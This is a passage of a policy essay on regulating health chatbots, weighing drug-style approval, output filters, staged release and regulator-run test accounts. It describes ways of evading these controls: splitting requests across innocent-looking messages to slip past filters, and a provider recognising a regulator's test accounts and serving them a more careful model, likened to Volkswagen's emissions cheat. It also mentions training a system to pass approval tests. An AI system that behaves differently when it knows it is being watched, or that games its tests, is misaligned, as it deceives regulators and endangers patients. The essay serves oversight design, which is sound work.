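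Their most serious doubt, about unknown harms, is weaker for health answers. Doctors know what too much paracetamol does, and testers can compare thousands of a chatbot's recommended doses with drug labels. The product is still hard to define, because a clinic can change a chatbot's medical advice by editing its standing instructions.

The AI Now Institute, whose report on the FDA appeared in the same year, argues for borrowing parts of the system. It says that the agency has the most power over a company before a product goes on sale, and that the system produces useful information because companies run trials they would otherwise skip. Carpenter and Ezell describe a related incentive. A drug company makes much of its money from new products, so it has good reason to keep the regulator's trust for the next application. Chinese advertisers who risk being banned from applying have a similar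 incentive.

Critics of approval argue that patients lose out while they wait. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs introduced each year in the United States fell by more than half after the 1962 law. He concluded that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Fewer new drugs were introduced in Britain in those years too, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

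The same argument applies to chatbots. If a new model cut dangerously wrong answers from 1% to 0.5% of 40 million a day, each day of delay would result in 200,000 extra dangerous answers, and a 60-day review would result in 12 million. If the new model were worse by the same margin, a review that stopped it would prevent as many over the same period. The value of the review therefore depends on how often new models are worse and how reliably the tests reveal it. Letting a company release a model to a small share of users during the review would give some people the benefit of a better model and limit the harm from a worse one.

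In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, explains that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the FDA's method because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A regulator looking for dangerous models could easily approve one that sometimes gets a child's dose wrong, so a government concerned about health answers would need separate medical tests.

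### Software that checks every answer

A regulator could approve an output filter, a second program that checks each of the chatbot's answers before the user sees it and blocks any it classifies as harmful. The approval could also cover the filter's settings and the message that replaces a blocked answer. Unlike sampling or testing before release, a filter checks every answer.

Filters make the same two kinds of mistake as the classifiers that pick out medical conversations. Suppose 1% of 40 million daily answers are bad, and a filter catches 95% of the bad ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the good ones:

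| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 bad answers | 380,000 | 20,000 |
| 39.6 million good answers | 396,000 | 39,204,000 |

The filter removes most of the danger, but more than half of the answers it blocks are good. If people reviewed all 776,000 blocked answers at three minutes each, this would take about 4,850 reviewers a day instead of 250,000. That is still a large staff, and users whose answers were blocked would have to wait.

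Filters can work well when the forbidden subject is clear. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters meant to stop a model from helping with chemical weapons and similar dangers. In an automated test, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

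Filtering out medical mistakes is harder, because an answer's safety can depend on the patient, as with ibuprofen and kidney disease. China's standard recommends a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, but the list has to cover only risks such as subversion, violence and discrimination. A keyword list can catch a phrase like "miracle cure" but not a wrong dose, which contains no suspicious words.

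A language model can review the whole conversation, including the patient's other medicines. Doctronic's proposal includes such a model, which checks every patient interaction. But if the reviewing model was trained on much the same text as the chatbot, it may make the same factual errors and approve the chatbot's mistakes. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring a reviewing model from another developer, or a direct comparison of each dose with the approved label.

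A provider whose filter annoys customers has a reason to loosen it quietly. Approval would therefore have to cover the filter's threshold, and the provider would have to keep records of what the filter blocked. Users can also evade the filter by spreading a request over several innocent-looking messages or by running an open-weight model without one.

### Regulators with their own AI

Regulators already use AI to search advertising. In announcing its crackdown in September 2025, the FDA said it was using AI to find and review drug advertisements. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body that acts mainly on published advertisements, has gone further. According to its annual report for 2024, its monitoring system processed 28 million advertisements that year, up from 3 million in 2023, and accounted for 94% of the advertisements that the Authority had changed or withdrawn.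 These figures don't measure how many advertisements that broke the rules were missed by the system.

To monitor a chatbot, a regulator could open ordinary accounts and have software ask thousands of health questions every day. Some questions would come from invented patients with kidney disease, a pregnancy or a long list of medicines. The software would compare each answer with the approved label and with the previous day's answer, and pass doubtful answers to a person. It could also flag any brand that one chatbot mentions suspiciously often. Officials would not need to read users' private conversations.

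A chatbot provider could learn to recognise a regulator's test accounts and serve them a more careful model. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way, admitting in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Officials would have to vary their accounts and questions, and compare the results with a sample of real answers from the provider's records. An AI judge would also make mistakes, so it would be safer to use its findings to start an investigation than to impose a fine automatically.

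### What each option fixes

| Option | What it fixes in advance | Evasion it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Approved texts | The exact wording | Adding unapproved text around the card, or showing a card that favours a sponsor |
| Approved templates | The wording, formula and limits | Entering false details to get a different answer |
| Professional sign-off | Who must decide and who is responsible | Signing without reading, or calling therapy self-help |
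| Staged release | The amount of human review at each stage | Earning autonomy with a cautious version, then loosening it |
| System approval | The tests, the pass mark and sometimes the permitted changes | Training the system to pass the test, or altering it afterwards |
| Output filter | The kinds of answer to block and the threshold | Rewording requests, quietly lowering the threshold, or using a model without a filter |
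| Monitoring by regulators | Nothing, unless the regulator publishes its questions | Recognising the regulator's accounts and treating them better |
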